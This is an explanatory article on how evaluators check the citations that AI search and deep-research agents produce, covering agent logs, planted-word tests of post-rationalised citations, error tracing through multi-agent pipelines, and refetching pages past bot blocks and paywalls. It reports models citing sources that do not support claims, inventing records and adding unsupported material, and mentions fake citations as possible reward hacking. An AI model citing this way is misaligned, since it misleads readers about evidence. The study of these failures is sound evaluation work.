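The 0.7% is hard to compare with the rates above because it is for database identifiers rather than web addresses. PubMed numbers its records almost consecutively, so a made-up number will usually belong to some real article. Trial registry numbers have much larger gaps, so a made-up one is more likely to match no trial. This may be why GLM-5.1's fabrications, which lowered its existence rate to 84.7%, were mostly trial numbers.

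In one of Jeong's examples, a model generated the claim that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic disease. The figure was roughly correct, and the right trial was named in the text. But the cited PubMed number belongs to an eye study with no mention of a vaccine. This citation passes an existence check, as a soft 404 would.

Jeong had a language model judge whether the title and abstract of each real record supported the claim. Of 4,649 citations, the model judged that 15.9% did not support the claim at all, 46.7% supported it partially and 37.4% supported it fully. With Claude Opus 4.7 as a second judge, the unsupported share was 10.6%. The share was 16.1% when 149 papers were judged on their full text, so the failures don't seem to come from using only abstracts. In a small check, people without medical training flagged fewer citations than the models did.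 Jeong has not yet compared the verdicts with those of medical experts.

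## Whether the agent opened the page and used it

In Jeong's example of a vaccine claim that cites an eye study, the cited record exists, but the answer alone doesn't show how the citation got there. The model may have opened the wrong record, picked it from a list of search results or written the record number from memory. An evaluator can often tell which from the agent log, which contains the agent's searches, the pages it opened and the text it got back. Establishing whether the agent then relied on that text is harder and takes experiments.

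### Comparing citations with the log

The evaluator lists the addresses cited in the report and looks for each one in the log. The same page can have several addresses, so a program has to standardize them first. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, removed the parameters at the end of each address, so that a link with a tracking code matches the same link without one. But some sites use parameters to choose the page, so this rule can treat two different articles as one. Redirects cause the opposite error, because the program finds no match when the agent opens a short link and the report cites the long address it leads to. It is safer to remove only known tracking codes and to log the final address of each download.

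Even a correct match can mean different things. For the bus report, the log might contain any of the following:

| What the log contains | What the agent had to go on |
|---|---|
| No trace of the authority's page | Its training, or a page missing from the log |
| The page in a list of search results | The title "Ridership 2025" and a snippet |
| A download of the page without the ridership sentence | Whatever part of the page came back |
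| The ridership sentence, in the text given to the model that wrote the claim | The evidence itself |

An agent can open a page without receiving the relevant passage, because its software often shortens long pages. Hirsch and colleagues describe the limits in two open-source systems. In MS-Agent, a small model summarises at most 50,000 characters of each page and extracts key excerpts. TrajectoryKit summarises at most 200,000 characters per page. No model receives the text beyond the limit, and the model that writes the report may receive only the summary.

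In a system with several agents, the evaluator also has to check which of them received the passage. Nvidia's AI-Q lets its orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report, request a list of all the web addresses verified during the run, with their titles. One agent may have read the bus page in full while the orchestrator cites it from the title alone. The evaluator therefore has to look for the passage in the text the writing model received, which requires a log that keeps that text as well as the addresses.

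This comparison can reveal problems that a check against the cited page would miss. A sentence in one AI-Q report described a Japanese study of consumers' willingness to pay for food safety. Nothing the orchestrator had received supported two parts of the sentence, but the cited page does discuss some of the points. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that the model had learned about the subject in training. An evaluator with only the page might have given the sentence partial credit without noticing that the agent had added material of its own.

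### What products disclose

A cited address missing from the log counts against the agent only if the log is complete. Strauss and colleagues studied about 14,000 answers from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models with web search. LMArena, a site for comparing chatbots, had collected the answers in March and April 2025. In the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o models, 7% of the citations did not appear in the search logs. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have trimmed the logs too heavily, or that the models may have cited pages from memory.

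There is some evidence that OpenAI trimmed its logs. The median GPT-4o answer had two pages in its log and cited two, whereas the median answer from Perplexity's Sonar models had ten and cited five. A search model would rarely use almost every page it found, so Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI disclosed little beyond the pages the answer cited. They also count the missing 7% as evidence of hidden visits, but invented addresses would look the same in the data. Rao and colleagues' existence test could help distinguish the two. It found likely fabrications among the links from GPT-4o search preview, so some of the missing 7% may well be invented.

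The agent may not have read every page that appears in its search log. Strauss and colleagues treat every address in a log as a page the model consumed, though some may only have been listed in search results. OpenAI's and Microsoft's tools record searches and page openings separately, which removes some of this ambiguity for developers. But a record that the agent opened a page doesn't show what text it received.

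Other products disclose less. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that browse the web and then produce documents, spreadsheets or slides. Of the 2,716 steps in its evaluation, 189 use the list of addresses the agent opened to check whether it visited relevant websites. The best performer, Perplexity's Comet browser, returns no such list, so the researchers had to check those steps by hand. An outside evaluator who receives only a finished report from a product like this can't check which sites the agent visited, even by hand.

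Open-source systems give evaluators more access, but using it takes work. Hirsch and colleagues added their own logging code to AI-Q and wrote a separate program for each of their three systems to extract what each agent had received and produced. Strauss and colleagues want providers to disclose every retrieval step in a common format, with a stable identifier for each page. They point out that existing monitoring tools can record this.

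### Text from a search engine's copy

A chatbot can also receive a page's text without visiting the site. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up 20 websites about invented people and companies to find out where chatbots get their text. Each site had ten details, such as a home town or a favourite food, that changed with the visitor. Google's crawler might read that Alice came from New York, while another program read Los Angeles. If a chatbot later answered "New York", its text had probably come through Google.

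The researchers identified visitors by the name each program gave and the network it came from. After two months they asked 22 chatbots about the sites, and 18 returned details that the researchers could trace to a visitor. To reduce the risk of lucky guesses, they ignored any match that was based on a single detail.

Seiden and colleagues found that 10 of the 18 chatbots returned text that the sites had served only to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave (11 with Kimi, which they list separately). Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot used their own company's crawler, but the other eight, including Claude, Grok and Perplexity, relied on another company's. The visits came from the networks the researchers expected for those search engines, so they concluded that the chatbots were using search results and not sending crawlers under a false name.

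They then took ten of the sites offline and told all crawlers to stay away from the other ten. One and two weeks later, they asked the chatbots again. Twelve of the 18 chatbots still returned content from both groups of sites, which means many must have been using stored copies.

This limits what an evaluator can learn from a website's server logs. If the transport authority's server has no record of a visit, the agent may still have received the page from a search engine. The experiment also can't show how much of the page a chatbot received, since a few matching details could come from a snippet or from a full stored copy. Seiden and colleagues tested ordinary chatbots from one university network, on small sites that nobody had reason to visit. A deep-research agent that opens dozens of pages may fetch more of them live.

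### Citations that follow planted words

Even if the log shows that the model received the right passage, the citation may be post-rationalised, meaning that the model attached it to a claim it had already reached. Wallat and colleagues designed an experiment to detect this in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them.

In one experiment, researchers gave a model real search queries from the Natural Questions dataset, each with five short Wikipedia passages. From each answer they took a few cited words, such as "Emperor penguin" in an answer about the world's largest penguin. They added those words to the end of a passage about something else and asked the question again. A model that cites this passage is probably matching words, because the addition doesn't make the passage evidence for the answer.

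Command R+ cited the altered passage in 116 of 936 cases (12%) when the passage was random. The rate rose to 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but had not cited, and was 55% for passages it had cited for something else. According to the paper's abstract, "up to 57%" of citations lack faithfulness, which is easy to misread because the 57% is the share of altered passages that the model cited under one condition. It doesn't measure how many of the model's ordinary citations are post-rationalised.

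The experiment also can't show that the answer came from memory. Command R+ might have read about the penguin in the right passage and then cited the wrong one. Cohere's procedure makes this quite plausible, because the model first writes the answer without citations, then writes it again with them.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents.) They added a control to find out how often the model would cite the passage without the planted words. The effect of the planting is the difference between the two rates:

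effect = citation rate with the words planted − citation rate without them

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary instead, although the Ledger article was still available.

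The table compares the two experiments on Natural Questions, counting only citations attached to the claim that supplied the words.

| Passage that received the planted words | Command R+ | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, nothing planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 116 of 936 (12%) | 40 of 371 (10.8%) | 0 of 371 |
| Retrieved but not cited | 57% | 52 of 371 (14.0%) | 0 of 371 |
| Cited for another sentence | 55% | 9 of 69 (13.0%) | 0 of 69 |

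Khan and Bhuyan found that, across all their models and datasets, the models cited the random, unrelated passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases when no words were planted. So the planted words, rather than the unrelated passage itself, attracted the citations.

They also object to how Wallat and colleagues counted. Of the 1,344 tests, the 936 cases appear to be those in which the second answer repeated the chosen words. But models often repeat their own wording, and in the reproduction the words came back in 60% to 74% of answers even when nothing had been planted. Repetition therefore doesn't show that the planting worked, and is a poor reason to drop the other cases. If all 1,344 tests count, the 12% becomes 8.6%, which is still well above zero.

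The difference is much larger for passages that the model had retrieved but not cited, where the rate fell from 57% to 14%. The control can't explain this drop, because removing the planted words restores the original input and answer. Part of the reason may be that Khan and Bhuyan's instructions allowed one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original source, whereas Command R+ could cite both. Cohere's procedure also has the model pick out relevant passages first, which may have removed many of the random passages and kept the rate for those low.

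Khan and Bhuyan warn most strongly about passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. If any citation of the passage counts, the citation rate is between 79% and 90% with planted words. Without them it is 100%, because the experiment selects passages that the model has already cited. This probably doesn't undermine the 55% for Command R+, since Wallat and colleagues report looking for citations attached to the planted statement.

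The effect also depends on the text. For passages that the model had retrieved but not cited, it was 9% to 15% on the three Wikipedia-based datasets but only 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses other web pages. Deep-research agents mostly read the wider web, so the lower figure may apply better to them. However, the RAGTruth answers were also longer, and Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which difference lowered the figure.

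They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one, R-Search, did slightly worse on RAGTruth. The experiment probably could not have detected improvements much smaller than seven percentage points, and the agents worked from supplied passages instead of searching. Still, the result makes sense because the agents' training did not reward citing the right passage.

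Some of these citations may have a more innocent explanation. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage did contain some of the answer's words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and did not check the cases by hand. This explanation is not very convincing for "Heath Ledger plays the", which ends before stating a claim, but other planted fragments may have come closer to stating the answer's claim.

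A more direct test would be to change the fact in the cited passage. If the authority's page showed 14% instead of 12%, an agent that relied on it should report 14% or find another source for 12%. Wallat and colleagues list this as a condition for faithful citation but did not test it. An evaluator would need to control what the agent reads, which is practical with an open-source system but would probably mean hosting the page for a commercial one.

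### Finding the agent that lost the support

Hirsch and colleagues trace a bad sentence backwards through the log to find the handover at which it lost its support. They start with sentences in the final report that need a citation but lack adequate support from their cited sources. For each one, a language model compares the sentence with what the last agent received:

1. It extracts every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't fully support it, the agent added something, and the error is a hallucination.
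2. It sets aside passages that arrived without a citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited material.
3. It looks at the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the agent dropped them.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear on the sentence. If these don't support it, the agent left out a source that it needed.

If the sentence passes, the program moves back to the agent that wrote the supporting passages and repeats the test there. It stops at the first error, or when it reaches the original web page.

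Suppose a researcher agent reads that bus ridership rose 12% in the first half of 2025, but writes in its notes that ridership rose 12% over the whole year. The orchestrator copies that sentence and the link. The program checks the orchestrator first and passes it, because its sentence matches the notes. The program then checks the researcher's notes against the page and finds that the page's figure covers only six months.

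In a real AI-Q example, the mistake began even earlier, in a search service's summary of several articles about a new US Space Force office. The summary included a plan to put tracking data into shared databases, which none of the articles mentioned. The researcher repeated the plan with links to real articles, and the orchestrator passed it on. A log of opened pages would not have revealed the mistake, because it came from the summary.

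Hirsch and colleagues traced errors in three systems on 20 questions from DeepResearch Bench.

| System | Sentences with adequate citations | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

In AI-Q, the researcher accounted for another 14.8% of the errors and the search summaries for 0.4%. In MS-Agent, the remaining 47.4% came from the reporter, which drafts the report before the orchestrator edits it. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of web pages. Such citations are useless to a reader but easier to fix than invented facts. TrajectoryKit, which uses a much smaller model throughout, often attached precise statistics to sources that did not contain them.

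The orchestrator accounts for a large share of the errors in AI-Q's reports, but the researcher agent makes errors more often. In separate tests of each agent's sentences, 30.9% of the orchestrator's and 70.8% of the researcher's contained errors. Many of the researcher's errors never reach the report. The tracing method also tends to attribute errors to the last agent, because it works backward and stops at the first error it finds. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the link, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

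The language model also makes mistakes when it identifies the source of an error. Its labels matched the human reviewers' final labels for 76% of 50 AI-Q sentences. If mistakes at successive agents were independent, a trace through two agents would be right about 58% of the time (0.76 × 0.76). The method is better for finding patterns across many reports than for determining which agent caused a single error.

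Those patterns can help identify possible fixes. Hirsch and colleagues tried giving AI-Q's orchestrator the original search snippets instead of the researcher's notes. In a separate test, they told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Each change raised the share of adequately cited sentences from 64.5% to about 70%, but this gain is uncertain because the standard errors are three to four points. The share of relevant citations also rose, from 87.6% to 94.1% with the snippets and to 91.0% with the instruction.

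### Whether a reader should care

Post-rationalisation may seem harmless to a reader who only wants to confirm a claim. People also do it when they remember a fact and then look up a source for it.

Khan and Bhuyan think post-rationalisation is worse than an ordinary error because a reader may find the claim's wording on the cited page and be falsely reassured. I think this underestimates careful readers. Someone who opens the cartoon summary and finds "Heath Ledger plays the" at the end has not found support for the claim, and a good judge would reject the citation without knowing how it came about.

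The bigger danger is that a model cites a page because it agrees with the answer the model had before searching. Suppose that answer is that bus ridership rose 12%, and the search returns one page that gives 12% and two that give 9%. If the model only looks for a match, it will cite the page with 12% and ignore the others. The citation passes a support check, and a reader who opens it becomes more confident in a figure that most of the search results contradict.

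An evaluator with a full log can check for this without knowing what happened inside the model. If the log contains the two pages that give 9%, the agent received conflicting evidence and left it out of the report. That omission is worth knowing about even if the 12% came from the cited page.

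## What comes back when an evaluator fetches the page again

Most evaluators don't have the agent's log, so they fetch each cited page again for the judge to read. They may get the whole page, part of it, or a check that the visitor is human.

### Ways to fetch a page

The simplest method is a plain download. A program requests the address, follows any redirects and saves the file the server sends, which usually takes a second or two. But many sites send a nearly empty page and fill it in with JavaScript, code that runs in the visitor's browser. A plain download doesn't run that code, so if the transport authority's site works this way, the file may contain the menu and footer but not the 12% figure.

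A rendered visit solves this by opening the address in a real browser, usually a "headless" one with no visible window. The program waits for the scripts to finish, then saves the text a visitor would see. This is much slower, and some sites block headless browsers.

The evaluator can also use an outside service to fetch pages. DeepResearch Bench uses Jina AI's *Reader*. According to its documentation, Reader chooses between a plain download and headless Chrome by default, and filters the page for its main text. It may return a copy up to an hour old, and on some sites it captures the placeholder text that appears before the real content loads. Users can override all of this, for example by bypassing the stored copy or waiting for a particular part of the page to load, but an evaluator who keeps the defaults may not know which method produced the text.

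Some fetches fail before they reach a website. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) describes a case where DeepResearch Bench's extractor mistook a journal reference for a web address. The evaluation program sent the reference to Jina's service, which returned an error. Other requests timed out or exceeded rate limits.

After the download, a program has to separate the page's text from its code and menus. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used three extraction methods, moving to the next when one failed, and kept up to 50,000 characters per page. Onweller and colleagues cut the text to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, before asking a judge whether the page was relevant. That cut would remove a figure deep inside a long annual report, even after a perfect download. Extraction can also scramble tables in PDFs, and *CompareDR* tells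 its judge not to settle exact arithmetic from PDF tables or formulas marked as unverified.

### Seven outcomes behind a success code

Zhang's test for soft 404s was part of a larger study of what servers send with code 200. Over three days in October 2026, Zhang fetched 7,293 pages both by plain download and in headless Chromium. About two-thirds of the pages were cited in ExpertQA answers, and the rest came from the sites in the soft-404 test.

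The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash then sorted the successful plain downloads into seven outcomes. Its input for each one was the address, the title, the first 3,000 characters of text and an excerpt from the browser's version.

| Outcome | Example | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The text of an article or product page | 3,575 |
| Block page | A notice that the site does not support the visitor's location | 83 |
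| Challenge | A bot check or an image captcha | 159 |
| Shell | A product listing that only says "Loading" | 354 |
| Error or substitute page | The home page in place of the requested article | 341 |
| Parked page | A hosting company's placeholder | 27 |
| Consent wall | A publisher's privacy notice in front of an article | 21 |

The counts include 172 responses to addresses that Zhang had made up, which explains many of the error and substitute pages.

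If the fetch returns a shell, the evaluator has reason to try again with a browser. A block page or a challenge shows only that the site refused this request. An error page or a parked page suggests that the content is gone, although the site may have moved it.

A single label for everything the judge could not verify hides these differences. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), the judge labelled 2.74% of 6,852 citations "unverifiable". In 23.9% of those cases, its reasoning mentioned access problems, such as a 403 error from a publisher or a page that would not load. According to the paper, the label therefore mixes citations for which the evidence was inconclusive with citations whose pages the judge couldn't open. Medical citations received the label more often because of paywalls, so the higher rate does not reflect how often models invent medical sources.

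### When part of the page is missing

A download can contain real content and still lack the part that matters. Zhang measures this by retention, which compares the plain download with the browser's version:

retention = (share of the browser version's sentences found in the download + share of its numbers found in the download) ÷ 2

If the page has no numbers, only the sentences count. Zhang treats a download as unusable if its retention is below 0.5, even if the language model labelled it as content. If the browser failed to get the content, there is nothing to compare the download with, so a download labelled as content counts as usable.

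Median retention was 0.985 among the 3,307 pages where both methods returned content, and only 2.3% of those pages fell below 0.5. But 17.3% had lost more than a tenth of their sentences and numbers, so about 15% passed despite a noticeable gap.

A small gap in the fetched text can make a citation check fail. Suppose the browser shows 20 sentences and 10 numbers on the transport authority's page, and the plain download has 19 of the sentences and 2 of the numbers. The download passes with a retention of (0.95 + 0.20) ÷ 2 = 0.575, but the missing sentence may be the one about bus ridership. Retention is a reasonable measure of how well a method fetches pages in general. An evaluator checking a particular claim should also look for the claim's figures and names in the downloaded text, and fetch the page in a browser if they are absent.

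### How often the text is missing

Of the 7,293 pages, 60.2% returned code 200 to the plain download. By the automatic labels, 20.9% of these apparent successes lacked the page's main content. The rate ranged from 9.8% for pages listed for AI systems to 26.3% for the most popular sites. Zhang had chosen the pages listed for AI systems from links recorded as working. The overall rate changes only to 20.0% with a retention threshold of 0.3 and to 23.5% with a threshold of 0.7.

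The results were worse for the pages cited in ExpertQA. Sites refused the plain download for 25.7% of them, with codes such as 403. 52.1% returned code 200, but 23.2% of those responses were unusable, so only about 40% of the cited pages returned usable text (52.1% × 0.768). An evaluator who trusted the status code would count 52% as available and greatly overestimate how many pages had changed since the citation.

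Block pages and challenges made up 8.2% of the fetches of cited pages that appeared to succeed, and two-thirds of them came from Scribd, MDPI, BioMed Central and Springer. An agent that cites many journal articles will therefore be harder to check than one that cites mostly news, even if both cite equally well.

ExpertQA's citations date from 2023, so some of the pages may have disappeared since then. But Seo and colleagues had similar trouble with answers collected in March and April 2026. They tried to fetch 396,670 pages cited by ten models with web search, using a headless browser first and a plain download if that failed. They retrieved 58.3% of the pages.

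Bot blocking and pages that did not render properly caused 48.6% of the failures, the largest share. Another 26.1% were PDFs and office documents, which the program was not built to read. These failures are avoidable, since services such as Jina's can read both formats. If Seo and colleagues had recovered all of these files, they would have retrieved 69% of the pages.

The failures also changed the mix of sources that the judge saw. Seo and colleagues could not fetch 67.9% of addresses on forums and question-and-answer sites, compared with 19.6% on news sites. As a result, forums fell from 16.6% of the cited addresses to 8.6% of those retrieved. (These breakdowns count about 39,000 more addresses than the rest of the paper, so the failure rates by type may be slightly low.)

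### Detecting an unusable download

Zhang tested several ways to detect unusable responses from the plain download alone. The test used 294 responses that a second AI system had reviewed, and 99 of them were unusable. Because 31 of those 99 came from requests for made-up addresses, the table also shows results for the other 68.

| Detector | Unusable responses found | Found among real pages only | Usable pages wrongly flagged |
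|---|---|---|---|
| Status code | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Short text | 76% | 81% | 7% |
| Similarity to the response for a made-up address | 35% | 7% | 3% |
| Redirect to the home page | 10% | 6% | 0% |
| Known phrases from block pages and challenges | 6% | 9% | 2% |
| Tuned combination | 86% | 79% | 6% |
| Language model given only instructions | 57% | 50% | 6% |
| Text classifier trained on labelled downloads | 91% | 87% | 13% |

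Checking the status code doesn't identify any bad downloads because every response in the test had code 200. Text length works well because shells, challenges and block pages are short. The combination flags a download if the text has fewer than 930 characters, a long address redirects to the home page, or the response resembles the site's response to a made-up address. Zhang tuned these rules on other sites, aiming for a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. The rate in the reviewed test was 5.6%.

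The combination finds 86% of the unusable responses, but it outperforms text length only on the made-up addresses. On real pages, text length alone finds slightly more of the unusable responses but also raises a few more false alarms. An evaluator who has already confirmed that the cited addresses exist could therefore start with a length check.

The combination missed 14 unusable responses. Nine were shells with enough menu and licence text to pass the length rule, such as sports pages whose scores had not loaded. The rule can also reject usable pages, since a complete press notice may well be shorter than 930 characters.

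Reading the text helped less than one might expect. The language model classified most shells as content. The trained classifier detected more unusable responses than the combination did, but it wrongly flagged 27% of the 33 usable ExpertQA pages. That sample is small, but it is the group most like the pages an evaluator would check.

Other citation checks use looser tests than these. Seo and colleagues reject a page if its text has fewer than 50 characters or matches one of 16 bot-blocking patterns. Their browser should load the content of many pages that arrive as empty shells, but longer bot challenges and error pages can still pass, so some of the pages they count as retrieved probably aren't the cited content. The judge that Du and colleagues use can only answer "support" or "not support", whatever the fetch returned.

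### When to open a browser

Rendering every page in a browser can recover missing content, but it is slow and doesn't always work. Zhang's median plain download took 1.6 seconds, compared with 19.7 seconds for a browser visit. The browser recovered the main content for 75% of the shells. It also got code 200 for 43.5% of the pages that had refused the plain download, though some of those responses were probably challenges or block pages. For 6.5% of the pages whose plain download had content, the browser returned a worse result, often because rendering had failed or a consent notice covered the text.

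Zhang used 920 pages that had returned code 200 to simulate a compromise, which was to download every page without a browser and then open a browser only for those that a detector flagged.

| Policy | Usable text obtained | Unusable download accepted | Pages rendered | Mean time per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never render | 74.3% | 25.7% | 0% | 2.5 s |
| Render everything | 80.3% | 0% | 100% | 20.6 s |
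| Render if the combination flags the page | 81.4% | 7.8% | 19.6% | 5.8 s |
| Render if the classifier flags the page | 81.6% | 6.4% | 22.9% | 6.6 s |

Rendering only the pages flagged by the combination takes less than a third as long as rendering every page. It also yields slightly more usable text, because it keeps good downloads that the browser would have spoiled.

The 0% for rendering everything is misleading because it counts only plain downloads accepted without further checking. The browser still failed to get usable text for 19.7% of the pages, and a judge who receives those results without a label is no better off. Rendered pages therefore need an outcome label too, under any policy.

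The time saved by selective rendering hardly matters for a single report. In Rao and colleagues' data, Gemini's agent averages 113 addresses per report. Checking them one at a time would take about 11 minutes with selective rendering and 39 minutes with a browser for every page. An evaluator could reasonably fetch every page both with and without a browser and keep the better text. For Seo and colleagues' 396,670 pages, selective rendering would take 27 days instead of 95, so it makes much more sense at that scale.

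### How far to trust the estimates

Zhang fetched everything from one network location in one three-day period, and expects the shares to differ elsewhere. The browser can also change them. In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited 10,000 popular sites with four browser set-ups from one data centre. Headless Chromium received a refusal code from 15% of the sites, compared with about 7% for the other three set-ups.

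Much of the difference came from the browser's name, which headless Chromium gives as "HeadlessChrome" with each request. Gundelach and colleagues removed the word and revisited the sites that had refused only this set-up, and 75% of those that responded no longer blocked it. Zhang's programs already used the name of an ordinary desktop Chrome, so an evaluator who keeps the default settings may see more refusals than Zhang did. Gundelach and colleagues also surveyed 81 papers that relied on automated browsing and found that 83% did not mention blocking.

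The automatic labels are another source of error. Zhang had a second model, Claude, review 300 responses from the test split, which is the fifth of the sites set aside for checking. The review lowered that split's share of apparently successful page downloads that were unusable from 25.5% to 20.0%. If the automatic labels overstate the share by the same proportion elsewhere, the 20.9% for all pages would be about 16%. But the 95% confidence interval for the reviewed figure is 13.3% to 27.7%, so the original 25.5% could still be right.

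To check the review, one person labelled 60 of its pages without seeing the models' labels, and agreed with it on whether the text was usable in 47 of 57 decidable cases. The person and the AI reviewer then discussed the ten disagreements and settled them all in the reviewer's favour. Most of the explanations are plausible. In six cases, for example, the person had judged the browser's version or the live site instead of the plain download. Still, the 47 of 57 is the only independent result. Before the discussion, the two agreed much less on which of the seven outcomes applied to a page, so the overall share of unusable downloads is more reliable than its breakdown into shells, challenges and the rest.

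## Pages served differently to the agent and the evaluator

An evaluator who downloads a page in full may still get different text than the agent did, even if both request the same address at the same moment. A website can vary the page according to the visitor's rough location, browser or program name, preferred language and format, and any cookies from an earlier login, all of which the request reveals.

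A refusal or a login form shows the evaluator that something is missing. A difference is harder to notice when the agent and the evaluator both get a normal page but only one of the pages contains the claim.

### Logins, subscriptions and licences

Suppose the bus report cites a newspaper article that gives the ridership figure in its eighth paragraph, but non-subscribers see only two paragraphs and an offer to subscribe. The evaluator will usually notice the offer. But if the text extractor discards it, the result looks like a short article that doesn't support the claim. One clue that the article was cut off is a search-engine snippet containing words missing from the download.

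The agent may have read the full article under a licensing deal, in which a publisher sells an AI company access to its text. The text can then reach the agent through a separate feed, with the article's public URL attached as the citation, while the evaluator sees only the paywall. An announced deal between the two companies makes this explanation more likely, but the evaluator can confirm which copy the agent used only by checking the agent log.

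An agent can also use its user's accounts. Some agents work inside the user's browser, where the user may already be logged in to a newspaper or a members' forum. Others have connectors to private stores such as a mailbox or a company's shared drive. If the bus report cites an internal forecast on such a drive, the evaluator will normally get a login page, which is easy to recognise. But some services return a 404 for private files so that strangers can't tell whether they exist. A public archive won't have a copy either, so Rao and colleagues' existence test would classify a real file as fabricated. If the address is on a company's own domain or a file-sharing service, the file may be private, and the user who requested the report can check whether it exists.

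### Different text at an open address

A software company might show a price of $20 to visitors in the United States and €22 to visitors in Germany. If the report gives $20 and the evaluator works from Germany, the page seems to contradict the claim. Some of the block pages Zhang received gave the visitor's location as the reason, but a different price comes with no such notice. The evaluator can look for a currency or language that doesn't match the report, and fetch the page again from the country where the agent probably was. Language settings can cause the same problem, since a site may offer its English and French text at one address and omit some details from the translation.

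Personalisation is harder to detect because the evaluator's copy looks complete. A newspaper may arrange its front page according to what each visitor has read before, and a shop may test two prices on random visitors. Fetching the page several times, with cookies cleared in between, may show that the relevant text changes, but this won't help if the text depends on the history of the user's account.

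Some sites also offer a Markdown version of their pages, which a program can get by requesting that format at the usual address. Zhang found 107 such sites among the 10,000 most popular, or about 1%. Markdown suits an agent because it has no menus or scripts, but this version may omit a chart or be older than the page people see. An evaluator who never requests Markdown won't know it exists, though requesting and comparing both versions takes only seconds. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that sites publish both pages for people and pages for agents during a transition to a web designed for agents. If many sites did this, a reader who followed a link would often see different text from the text the agent used.

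A site can also deliberately serve different text depending on the visitor's declared name or network, as Seiden and colleagues did on their test sites. An evaluator can discover this only by comparing copies fetched under different identities.

### When a site recognises only one of the two as a bot

The agent and the evaluator's program are both automated, but a site may detect only one of them. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) studied seven agents that operate a web browser, including OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. Such agents can run on the user's computer, so their requests come from a home network under an ordinary browser's name. Cloudflare's bot detection blocked only one of the seven on the study's test site. Sites may treat an evaluator's program running in a data centre much worse.

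This advantage may not last. Wang and colleagues trained their own detector on how the agents typed, scrolled and moved the mouse, and it detected all seven agents. But the agents' tasks were booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. An agent that only opens and reads an article gives a detector less behavior to analyze.

The evaluator can test for bot detection by opening the page in an ordinary browser window. Gundelach and colleagues found that 772 sites blocked Chromium only when it ran without a visible window, while 14 blocked it only when the window was visible. But they also found 282 sites that blocked every browser set-up that got a response. They suggest that some of these sites may block the visitor's country or network, in which case switching browsers won't help.

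A site's refusal to serve a page may also look like a server fault. Of 110 sites on Akamai's network that refused at least one browser, 103 sent error pages with no sign of a bot-detection product. An evaluator who gets such a page could easily record the citation as dead.

### Which sources go missing

Gundelach and colleagues found that blocking depends much more on a site's hosting company than on its popularity. Among popular sites on Cloudflare, 37.0% blocked at least one of the four browser set-ups, compared with 26.4% on Akamai and 5.1% on Google. Because pages don't go missing at random, an evaluator can't treat the remaining pages as a fair sample. Two equally good sources can have very different chances of being checked, and the evaluator can't easily predict which will be missing.

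Reputable news publishers have been quicker than less reputable ones to restrict AI crawlers. Zhao and Berman (2026) report in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* that about 75% of the top publishers banned these crawlers at some point from mid-2023 onwards. The publishers used robots.txt, a file that lists the programs a site doesn't want to visit it, though programs can ignore it. Some publishers lifted their bans in 2024, perhaps because they were losing traffic. Zhao and Berman estimate that a ban reduced weekly visits by about 7%. A site's policy can therefore change between the agent's visit and the evaluator's check.

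Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared about 3,300 reputable news sites with about 670 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. They read each site's robots.txt file. To test which sites actually refused requests, they also requested each homepage under a neutral name and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, ClaudeBot and Anthropic-AI, changing only the name.

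| | Reputable news | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Bans at least one AI crawler in robots.txt | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Refuses Anthropic-AI | 18.0% | 10.2% |
| Refuses ClaudeBot | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| Refuses both | 16.9% | 9.8% |

(The first row counts only sites that have a robots.txt file.)

The two groups differ greatly in robots.txt bans, but the gap in actual refusals depends on the crawler. The groups refused ClaudeBot about equally often, so the difference in the last row comes from refusals of Anthropic-AI.

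Every site in the last three rows had delivered its homepage to the same program under a neutral name, so an evaluator who doesn't use an AI crawler's name could probably have fetched those homepages. The experiment therefore doesn't show that evaluators lose access to reputable news. The refusals would affect an agent that identifies itself as an AI crawler, or an evaluator whose fetching service does so. An evaluator who chooses to obey the robots.txt rules for AI crawlers would lose access to far more reputable sites than misinformation sites.

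The re-fetch by Seo and colleagues suggests the opposite. News sites had the lowest failure rate of any type (19.6%) and forums the highest (67.9%). The rate was 28.6% for commercial and other sites, 33.3% for governments and organisations, 37.0% for academic sites, and 55.0% for blogs and social media. Some of the academic and government failures were probably unread PDFs. But the sample contained only pages that models had cited. A newspaper that blocks AI search tools may never be cited, in which case it wouldn't add to the failure rate.

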